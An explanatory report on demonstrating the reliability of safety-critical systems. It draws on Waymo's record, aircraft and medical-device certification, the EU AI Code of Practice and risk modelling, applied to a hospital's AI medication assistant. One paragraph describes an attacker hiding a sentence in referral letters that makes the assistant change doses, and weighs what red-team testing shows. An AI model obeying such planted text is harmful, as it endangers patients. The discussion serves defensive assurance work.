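A system that has run without failure for a given time has a 50:50 chance of running without failure for at least that long again. If a hospital has seen 90,000 clean lists, it has an even chance of another 90,000 and a 90% chance of another 10,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first see a billion hours without failure.

This result assumes that failures occur at a constant average rate and that future use resembles past use. It also assumes that the observer initially treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this last assumption is rather unrealistic, since an engineer nearly always knows something about a system.

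But an observer who starts out more confident gets most of their final confidence from that starting belief. In one example, the observer wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. To reach 50% after a clean test, the observer must have put the chance at 46% beforehand. Adding evidence of a good process to a clean test justifies only a slightly stronger claim.

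Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but longer tests make other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the software that checks the results does so correctly. They were disappointed that hardly anyone had collected data on how well the recommended engineering practices worked. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a nuclear reactor proposed for Britain had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than the one 20 years earlier.

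They also said that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. They rejected a common reading of their paper, that no one can ever show better than about one failure in 10,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases, though probably not all. If so, developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

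The most useful suggestion in the 1993 paper is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any stricter target required separate safety mechanisms.

The hospital could do the same for doses. After 60 days and 30,000 lists with no wrong dose, it could claim no more than one wrong dose in 10,000 lists. If its dose-checking program then stopped all of 300 realistic wrong doses planted by staff, it could claim that the program misses no more than one in 100. If the assistant and the program fail independently, a wrong dose would get past both in no more than about one list in a million. The hospital could be at least 90% confident in that figure, slightly less than in each claim alone. Testing that figure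 directly would take three million clean lists, or more than 16 years. But the assistant and the program can fail together, since an out-of-date body weight in the records, for example, could cause both to get the dose wrong.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars began with no operating record and now have a substantial one. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the zero-failure formula to estimate how many miles the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes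 accepts for components, the distance falls to about 64 million miles.

A real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. If that rate were the same as for human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so fewer than four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than human drivers'. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

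Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo says the total had reached 271.3 million miles across five urban areas by the end of June 2026. At its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo probably passed 275 million in early July.

The company compares its cars with human drivers in the same places. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published percentages and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

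| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Death alone | No separate figure | No separate figure | Not yet known |

Independent researchers found much the same. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), from the road-safety institute where the researchers work, puts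 the reduction in injury crashes at 81%. The researchers' judgements are subjective, but with a result so close to Waymo's own figure, the company's choice of method is unlikely to explain why its cars crash less than human drivers.

The data are now sufficient to conclude that, on ordinary streets in these cities, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver, including in the combined category of serious injury or death. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the company's miles in that state carry no passenger, which could lower its injury rate because nobody is inside the car to be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

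Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The figure of 275 million miles applies only to a record without any deaths, and Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents for lawyers, lists a fatal collision involving a driverless Waymo car in January 2025. Counting that collision raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. At its recent pace, Waymo would reach that distance around April 2027, if there are no more fatal collisions. The comparison would still be rough, because the national death rate includes freeway driving, which Waymo's figures leave out.

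Some narrower questions also remain open. Waymo's cars were in nine head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, a gap that could easily be chance. The cities get little or no snow, so the comparison does not test how the cars handle it. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so it does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Researchers cannot calculate comparable rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies publish few or no mileage figures.

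A single crash may also end a developer's chance to build a record. Teoh and colleagues point out that one crash was enough to shut down Uber's programme, and one was enough to shut down Cruise's. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. Neither company had driven far enough to show whether its crash was typical.

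Waymo had to start carrying passengers without the record it has now. To decide whether new software is ready, it uses other evidence, including a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The aviation industry also learns from aircraft in service, but regulators have to approve a new type before it has any service data.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

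Driving suits the formulas fairly well, because a large fleet meets much the same mix of streets and traffic every week. The hospital's lists fit them less well, partly because the lists may not be independent. A patient who stays five days may get five lists based on nearly the same records. If the assistant misreads those records once, it will probably misread them every day. In the extreme case, each patient's five lists are all right or all wrong, so 300,000 lists amount to only 60,000 independent trials. The hospital could then claim only one in 20,000, not one in 100,000.

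The formulas also assume that people keep using the system in the same way. Reliability, like safety, depends on the setting. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. With AI, the setting can change because the system has done well. After months of good drafts, automation bias may make clinicians check less carefully, a problem that IIHS also reports among drivers who supervise partly automated cars. Clinicians may also start using the assistant for complicated patients whose lists they used to write themselves. A year of clean signed lists would then reflect more careful checking than clinicians now do.

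Attackers are a more serious problem for these formulas. Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out as hardware does. Its failures look random because its inputs arrive at random and occasionally one triggers a fault. But an attacker chooses the inputs. Someone who finds a sentence that makes the assistant change a dose when it appears in a referral letter can put it in every letter they send. If none of the earlier letters contained that sentence, the hospital's 300,000 clean lists don't show how the assistant will respond to it.

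A red team can supply limited evidence here. If 300 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 similar attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A more inventive attacker might need far fewer attempts.

The system changes as well, even when the supplier is only correcting a fault. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a fix can introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. Evidence from some large systems suggested that after a long history of fixes, the next one was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because each release has too few to assess separately. This is a sensible way to measure the service's overall effect on safety, but a poor way to test the latest release.

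When the supplier replaces its model, the hospital could run the new one on all 90,000 old records, provided it has kept them and the lists clinicians signed. A program could then pick out every draft that differs from the signed list in a drug or a dose. If 2% differ, a pharmacist has 1,800 to check, which takes 150 hours at five minutes each, compared with 7,500 hours for all 90,000. If none of the differences is harmful, the hospital starts with evidence that the new model's rate of harmful errors is below about one in 30,000, as long as the signed lists were right, current patients are similar to the earlier ones and the supplier did not train the model on the old records. The hospital would still have to find out from live use whether clinicians notice the new model's mistakes as readily as they noticed the old one's.

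## How do older industries approve a system with no predecessor?

Regulators approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and it then proves about as reliable as they calculated. They could not have established that reliability by testing, because the usual target for a critical system is a billion hours between failures. In *The Aviation Paradox*, a sociological study of how regulators come to trust complex machines, Downer (2017) asks how the aviation industry achieves this and whether the nuclear industry could do the same.

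### Why airliners are so reliable

In the official account, engineers test an aircraft's parts and then calculate the reliability of the whole, assuming that redundant parts fail independently.

Downer objects that a test is informative only if it resembles real flying in every way that matters, and nobody can be sure that it does. For example, engineers test whether an engine survives a bird strike by firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, but specialists still argue about which birds to use, how many and how fast. The calculation has similar weaknesses. Birds fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely. Such imperfections hardly matter for most products, but they matter a great deal for a claim about a billion hours, because a cause of failure that appears once in ten million hours would make the claim false.

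By this reasoning, airliners should be less reliable than regulators say, but decades of service data show that they are not. Downer argues that regulators really rely on how earlier aircraft have performed, not on the tests. They check that the new aircraft differs only slightly and expect it to do about as well. This works because of two industry habits.

He calls the first **design stability**. Manufacturers have refined the same basic airliner for almost 70 years. Composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, which replace mechanical linkages with electronic signals, both promised large fuel savings, but manufacturers adopted them only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

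The second is **recursive practice**, which means investigating every failure and changing the design to prevent a repeat. Two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 because cracks started at the corners of their rectangular windows, a weakness the pressure tests had missed. Airliner windows have had rounded corners ever since. These lessons are very specific, so they accumulate only if the next aircraft is built much like the last one.

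Concorde, the supersonic airliner, broke with the standard design in its wings, alloys, landing gear and cruising height. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash. A single crash allows only a rough estimate of the crash rate, with a 95% range from about one in 9,000 flights to one in two million. Downer cites an estimate that someone who took a random airline flight every day would have an even chance of dying in a crash after 19,000 years, which is a risk of about one in ten million per flight. Even at the lowest rate in its range, Concorde was about five times as dangerous as a random airline flight.

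Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to demonstrate very low failure rates from their operating history. About 400 were operating in 2011. If all of them had run for 60 years without an accident, they would have accumulated some 210 million hours. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours at 95% confidence takes three billion. Reactor designs also vary widely, and engineers adapt each plant to its site. After the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters, nuclear experts argued that the designs of those reactors had little bearing on the safety of other plants. Downer points out that, by the same reasoning, accident-free years at one reactor aren't evidence that a different reactor is safe.

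### Could the rules explain it instead?

Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, note that Downer's view is unconventional and that industry authors usually credit aviation's safety to certification, a strong culture of compliance, and redundancy. If the usual explanation is right, another industry could copy the rules and get similar results without decades of near-identical products.

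Boeing's 787 Dreamliner seems to count against Downer's theory. Its structure is largely composite, and according to research by Slayton and Spinardi that Downer discusses, many aviation engineers consider the move to composites a radical innovation. Downer replies that the engineers' reaction shows how conservative the industry is, since composites already had a long military history. His reply is only partly convincing, because if he can reclassify any successful innovation as modest, no aircraft could count against his theory.

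Downer observes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that a regulator can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but no rule can perfectly define a light modification. Somebody has to judge whether a change is light, often with a lot of money at stake. Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an aircraft with decades of service, and Hayes and Skogstad cite the MAX's two crashes as an example of what happens when people underestimate the scale of a change.

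The article also shows why the rules matter. In January 2024 a panel came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts, a mistake that ordinary inspection should catch. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since rules and inspections prevent the failures that engineers already understand, and long experience with a stable design reveals the others. An AI company that copies aviation's procedures can expect to prevent known kinds of failure much sooner than it can expect to discover the rest.

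### Special conditions in American aviation

Regulators still need a procedure for truly new features. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions for a product when a "novel or unusual design feature" makes the existing standards inadequate or inappropriate for it. These conditions must provide safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The manufacturer then submits designs, test reports and calculations to show that the product meets both the special conditions and the ordinary rules that still apply.

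Electric aircraft engines are a recent example, because the engine standards were written for engines that burn fuel. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2021) covers two magniX engines. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) proposes conditions for a ZeroAvia engine, and the agency made them final on 18 March 2026. The second set drew partly on the first, according to *FAA Issues Special Conditions for ZeroAvia's ZA601 Electric Engine Certification* (2026), so a one-off solution had begun to become a precedent. ZeroAvia still waited over 22 months for the conditions after applying in May 2024. AI developers would release about six major models in that time, based on the rate of one every 110 days cited by Gomez and colleagues.

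The FAA also requires manufacturers to monitor a product after approval. They must report engine failures, fires caused by equipment and 11 other kinds of occurrence within 24 hours of determining that one has happened. They must also report any defect in a product that has left the factory if the defect could cause one of these occurrences.

Early ETOPS lets a manufacturer get an aircraft approved for certain remote routes before the aircraft has a service record. ETOPS is the special approval airlines need to fly these routes, which are far from any airport where the aircraft could land if an engine failed. For at least the first 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet, the manufacturer must track every relevant problem and propose a solution to the FAA. For a two-engine aircraft, tracking continues after that until the rate of engine shutdowns in flight is low enough and stable.

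For an aircraft allowed to fly up to three hours from an airport, the limit is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or about five in 250,000 hours. The tracking period is long enough to show whether shutdowns are much too frequent, but far too short to estimate the rate of a failure that occurs once in a billion hours. If the manufacturer later changes one system in an approved aircraft, it may need to track problems only in that system, provided the FAA agrees beforehand.

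For AI, the authorities are still working out which parts of this procedure they need. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The agency expects its general regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require any system to do its job and keep the effects of its failures acceptable. But it considers its detailed software guidance inadequate, because engineers normally trace each line of code back to a requirement, and nobody can do that with the thousands of numerical weights in a neural network. The FAA also warns that a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) may miss abnormal behaviour that nobody can identify beforehand. It suggests extensive stress tests of the AI component, with further tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

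The roadmap does not settle whether AI will need special conditions. For now, the FAA agrees on requirements with each company in papers written for each project, and it wants to gain experience with less critical functions first. The agency expects to take part directly in AI projects because of their "novel or unusual nature", according to Urban Air Mobility News. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, reports that it already uses special conditions to apply its AI guidance to certification projects.

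Hayes and Skogstad report that in both regions, AI currently may not perform safety-critical functions and no system may learn during flight. A manufacturer can collect data on each flight but must develop and recertify the software before using what it has learned. The hospital could set the same condition for its medication assistant, letting the supplier learn from clinicians' corrections but not change the model on the wards until someone has tested the new version.

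### Medical devices: equivalence or De Novo

US law offers makers of medical devices a more direct way to use a predecessor's record. For most new devices of moderate risk, section 510(k) of the law lets the maker show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, it must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

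A device maker that cannot find a suitable predicate can take the De Novo route if the device's risk is low or moderate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the general rules for devices, along with any special controls it writes for the new type, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. High-risk devices normally need premarket approval, which is stricter.

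The FDA used its De Novo pathway in 2018 to authorize IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist looking at them. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the system gave the right answer for 87.4% of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. A trial of this size measures common errors well, but a fault that appeared in none of the 900 patients could still affect one in 300.

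Once the FDA has granted a De Novo request, the device can serve as a predicate for others. EyeArt, another system for detecting diabetic eye disease, reached the market in 2020 through the 510(k) route with IDx-DR as its predicate. Using a predicate saves work and is reasonable when two products do the same job in much the same way.

Small increases in risk can add up because each new device can become the predicate for the next. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of a metal-on-metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR XL, through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many were failing. If every device carried 5% more risk than its predicate, which a trial could easily miss, the risk would be about 2.7 times as high after 20 steps.

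Some chains of predicates also start with devices sold before May 1976, whose safety nobody had systematically assessed. For this reason, the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) process could not in general establish that a device was safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. The institute did not claim that the devices on the market were unsafe.

The same concern applies to AI. In 2023 Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger examined AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2019 and 2021, and found that more than a third had a predicate with no AI in it. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, so a device that looked for disease could descend from one that measured something. Only a few recalls might have involved the AI itself, which is mildly reassuring, though the devices were still new. The FDA could reduce the problem by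 having makers compare a new device with the first one in the chain as well as the latest.

### Technology qualification in offshore engineering

Offshore engineers often have no predecessor to work from, because a deeper oil field may need equipment that nobody has built before. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore installations, has a recommended practice for such cases, DNV-RP-A203. It describes a process called technology qualification, which aims to provide evidence, with an acceptable level of confidence, that the technology will work within stated limits.

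The team starts by dividing the system into parts and rating the novelty of each one from 1 to 4:

| How familiar is the use? | Proven technology | Technology with a limited record | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Partly known | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Ordinary standards are enough for a part rated 1, but a part rated 2 or more must go through qualification. The team lists the ways the part could fail, decides what evidence would settle each doubt, and collects it through calculations, laboratory tests or prototype trials. It then judges whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable, and changes the design if it isn't.

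The hospital's dose-checking program would rate 1 because such programs are well established. The language model would rate 3 because it is a new technology doing a familiar job. If the hospital let the model prescribe without a clinician, the use would also be new and the rating would rise to 4. The hospital can use these ratings to decide where to spend its limited testing time and to see that removing the clinician would make it a different project.

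DNV applies technology qualification to new functions in autonomous and remotely operated ships, and in 2023 it published a separate recommended practice for systems that contain AI. Technology qualification has the same weakness as FMEA, because the team collects evidence only about failures it has thought of. Downer's point about tests also applies, since a prototype may work in a tank and fail at sea.

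### The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its own version of a predicate. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) describes the Code as voluntary and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. The Code's safety chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The chapter allows a developer to skip some of the work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

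The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. An older model can be the reference if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. Alternatively, it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it.
2. The developer has sufficient visibility into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
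3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

1. After looking for risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any way for the harm to come about that is materially different from those for the reference model.
2. The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
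3. No known difference between the models could be reasonably foreseen to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has materially increased.

The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty about the scores, the differences between the models and its knowledge of the reference model. It must also justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

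If the model qualifies, the developer does not have to commission independent evaluations of that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access for that purpose afterwards. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified, the developer is also exempt from updating its report every six months. The developer does not have to publish a summary of the report on a similarly safe model, but must still carry out its own risk assessment. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

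The conditions are stricter in one respect than those of the 510(k) route, which allows a new medical device to do more than its predicate if the maker can show that it is as safe. The rule on scores limits the provision mainly to models no more capable than an existing one, such as a cheaper version of a company's best model. That is a sensible use of the provision, because repeating every external test on a weaker model would take evaluators away from stronger ones.

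However, the provision relies on a predecessor's assessment rather than its operating record. None of the conditions requires the reference model to have been in use for a minimum time, so a model released last week could qualify if its report was complete. Models from before July 2025 can qualify without the full assessment, much as devices from before 1976 could serve as predicates, but they must still meet the conditions on visibility and other grounds for concern.

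The Code also does not say clearly whether a similarly safe model can become the reference for another. The most natural reading may be that it cannot, because such a model has skipped part of the full assessment. But a developer could argue that the model completed everything the Code required of it. The AI Office could settle this by stating that every comparison must go back to a model that outsiders have tested.

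The Code's treatment of incidents avoids the inconsistency that Downer found in the nuclear industry. The Code lists a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model as one example of a reason for a developer to update its report. "Similar model" includes the reference model, so a developer that relies on a predecessor's good assessment must also consider the predecessor's accidents.

### Can AI developers learn from service as aviation did?

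Popular AI systems accumulate operating experience much faster than aircraft. If people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, a fault that affects one conversation in a million will occur about 100 times on the first day. The developer can also correct the model for every user at once, whereas an airline has to modify its aircraft one by one. AI developers may therefore be better placed than aircraft manufacturers to learn from experience about common faults.

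But somebody has to notice the fault. A crash is hard to miss, while someone harmed by a chatbot's bad medical advice may never trace the harm to the advice. The worst harms are also too rare to show up in everyday use. If one user in a billion could get a model to help with a weapon, years might pass without an example, and the first one could be catastrophic.

The biggest difference between aviation and AI is how stable the designs are. Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten specialists in aviation safety or AI, eight of them in Europe. One said that manufacturers may spend five years researching, testing and qualifying a component and then avoid changing it. He or she worried that new versions of AI would arrive so quickly that "we don't even have the time to look back". Another pointed out that each round of training can create new hazards. The sample is too small to represent the industry,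 but every regulator in it described pressure from the pace of change.

Recursive practice also depends on finding the cause of a failure. Investigators traced the Comet crashes to the corners of the windows, so engineers knew what to change. One interviewee thought it almost impossible to trace an AI's failure this way. A developer can retrain the model until it stops making a particular mistake, but often can't say why it made the mistake or what else the retraining changed.

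Incident reporting is also incomplete. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, has collected more than a thousand cases, largely from news reports. These help teams spot kinds of harm they have not considered. But the reports rarely include the model version or the exact task, and nobody knows how many times the same system worked without trouble, so researchers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

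The EU Code asks for much better information. A signatory has to investigate each serious incident and report the chain of events, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. The deadline for the first report runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| What the model's involvement led to | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
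| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 |

These reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The Code does not require companies to share them with each other, although the AI Office can pass on what it learns. Near misses get less attention than in aviation, where a US aircraft manufacturer must report a dangerous defect even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A signatory to the Code must consider near misses in its own assessments, but has to report them to the authorities only as part of a pattern connected with a serious incident.

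The hospital can do better than this for its own assistant, because every correction a clinician makes to a draft is a record of a near miss. The hospital should have someone sort these corrections by cause, so that when it tests a new model on its old records, it can see which kinds of mistake have come back and which are new.

The hospital can also create some of the design stability that AI lacks. It could ask the supplier to keep the same version of the model for at least six months, except to correct a dangerous fault. It could choose an assistant built on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so that no outside company could replace the version it has tested. And it could change the rest of the system slowly, keeping the table of permitted doses, the screen layout and the rule about who signs the same for years, so that what it learns about them remains useful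 whichever model drafts the list.

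## How is risk estimated when there are no failure data?

The hospital can learn a lot about its assistant from clinicians' corrections, but only once the assistant is in use. Before deciding whether to switch it on, managers need some idea of how many patients it might harm. As there are no harms to count yet, the team can break the path to a harm into steps, estimate each step separately and combine the results. Specialists call this risk modelling.

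In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modeling into two tasks. Scenario building means laying out the steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation means judging how likely each step is and how bad the outcome would be. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that adapts methods from industries such as nuclear power to AI. They object that published estimates of AI risk mostly measure what a model can do. A high score on a test of hacking skill is an input to a risk model, but the score alone doesn't show how many companies criminals will hack or what the damage will cost.

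*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, the first large-scale use of diagrams called fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from a fault and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails.

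### From a wrong draft to a harmed patient

The hospital's event tree could have three steps. The ranges below are invented, but they are about as wide as those a careful team might give for a system with no operating record.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft contains an error | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
| The clinician misses the error | 5% | 12% | 30% |
| The missed error harms the patient | 10% | 20% | 40% |
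| **Patients harmed a year, from 182,500 lists** | **5** | **44** | **660** |

A patient is harmed only if all three things happen, so the team multiplies the probabilities. The central values give 0.01 × 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.00024, or about one harm per 4,200 lists, which is 44 a year.

The calculation is different when any one of several causes is enough to produce the failure. Suppose the assistant misreads a drug or dose in 0.4% of lists and relies on an out-of-date record in 0.6%. If the two causes are independent, the probability of at least one is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability of both, which is 0.4% + 0.6% − 0.0024%, or just under 1%.

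Each percentage must also be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose one patient in ten has a complicated history. The assistant gets 5.5% of these patients' lists wrong, and clinicians would miss 30% of the errors in them. For other patients, the error rate is 0.5% and the miss rate is 10%. Averaged over all lists, the error rate is 1% and the miss rate is 12%, the same as the team's central values. But more than half of the errors are in the complicated lists, where clinicians miss a larger share, so they miss 21% of all errors and the estimate rises from 44 harms a year to 77. The team should ask what share of wrong drafts clinicians would sign, rather than how careful they are with a typical list.

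### Where the numbers come from

The hospital could start with an analogous case by looking up how often pharmacists find mistakes in lists that clinicians wrote and signed themselves. This would give a rough rate of missed mistakes, though a machine's mistakes may be harder to spot than a colleague's because an invented allergy in a neat, complete draft looks more convincing than a writing error.

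Tests of the system are better evidence when they measure the step itself. For example, running the assistant on old records gives an error rate directly. Tests are much less informative about threats such as cyberattacks, because the risk also depends on whether people choose to attack and how defenders respond. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, conclude that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how often anyone would use it or how much damage would follow. Records of past incidents also have gaps, since they seldom show what an AI system contributed, and estimates of the damage vary greatly between sources.

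Experts have to estimate what remains. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. The hospital might ask five people what share of errors clinicians would miss and get 5%, 8%, 12%, 15% and 30%. The nurse who answered 30% might explain that tired doctors sign lists in seconds at the end of a night shift. Others who hadn't thought of this might raise their estimates. In a meeting, the nurse might have kept quiet after hearing a senior doctor say 5%.

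*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's method, uses a variant in which experts also discuss their answers between the two rounds. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the true value lies within that range. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people who have just imagined a very high and a very low value tend to give wider ranges.

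Some experts estimate better than others. An expert is well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. The organisers can check this with questions whose answers they already know, such as how many lists the pharmacy sent back last March. Someone whose "90% sure" ranges contain the right answer only four times in ten is overconfident. The organisers can then give more weight to the experts who did better, a practice that *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to Cooke's work in 1991. If a pharmacist puts the miss rate at 10% and a manager puts it at 3%, a plain average is 6.5%. If the pharmacist did well enough on the test questions to get four times the manager's weight, the average becomes 8.6%. Because test questions need known answers, they can't cover a new system, so someone who is well calibrated about pharmacies may be badly calibrated about AI.

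Knowing a subject well does not guarantee good forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions with the results of a randomised trial of how much language models improved people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is only one trial, but it suggests that a panel should include people who are good at estimating probabilities as well as people who know the field. Jackson and colleagues' participants were less sure that generalists could judge a highly technical step in a cyberattack.

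### What a simulation adds

Multiplying the three low values, and then the three high values, gives the full range of 5 to 660 harms a year. Many teams then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range and multiplies the values, thousands of times over. If each doubling within a range is equally likely, half of the hospital's results will be above about 55 harms a year, and nine in ten will be between 14 and 220. The middle result is higher than 44 because the team's central error rate, 1%, is towards the low end of its range.

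The range of 14 to 220 reflects no more knowledge of the assistant than the range of 5 to 660, although it looks much more informative. It is narrower partly because it leaves out the most extreme tenth of the results, but mostly because the computer chose the three values independently. For a result to come close to 660, all three values must be very high, which rarely happens.

The three values could easily be high together. A staff shortage would make clinicians miss more errors and leave nurses less time to notice a patient reacting badly. The team may also have been too optimistic about all three. If the inputs always rose and fell together, nine in ten results from the same table would lie between 6 and 510. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independent inputs and that this is rarely justified. Checking the assumption becomes harder as a model grows,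 because five inputs have ten pairs that might be linked and ten inputs have 45.

A simulation can still show how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. In the hospital's table, the error rate and the miss rate each span a factor of six, while the chance of harm spans a factor of four. Measuring either of the first two would therefore help most, and the miss rate takes much less staff time to measure. Suppose staff plant 200 realistic errors in the drafts and clinicians miss 24. The true miss rate is then probably between 8% and 17%, and the full range shrinks from 5–660 harms a year to about 7–380. At five minutes per planted error, this takes a pharmacist about 17 hours. A test on 3,000 old records would narrow the error rate by a similar amount but take 250 hours. The planted errors would have to resemble the assistant's own mistakes and appear in the lists of the same kinds of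 patients, or the result would not be the miss rate for the assistant's real errors.

### A published model of AI-assisted ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. The researchers first estimated these without AI, then asked how they would change if attackers had an AI that could solve certain benchmark tasks.

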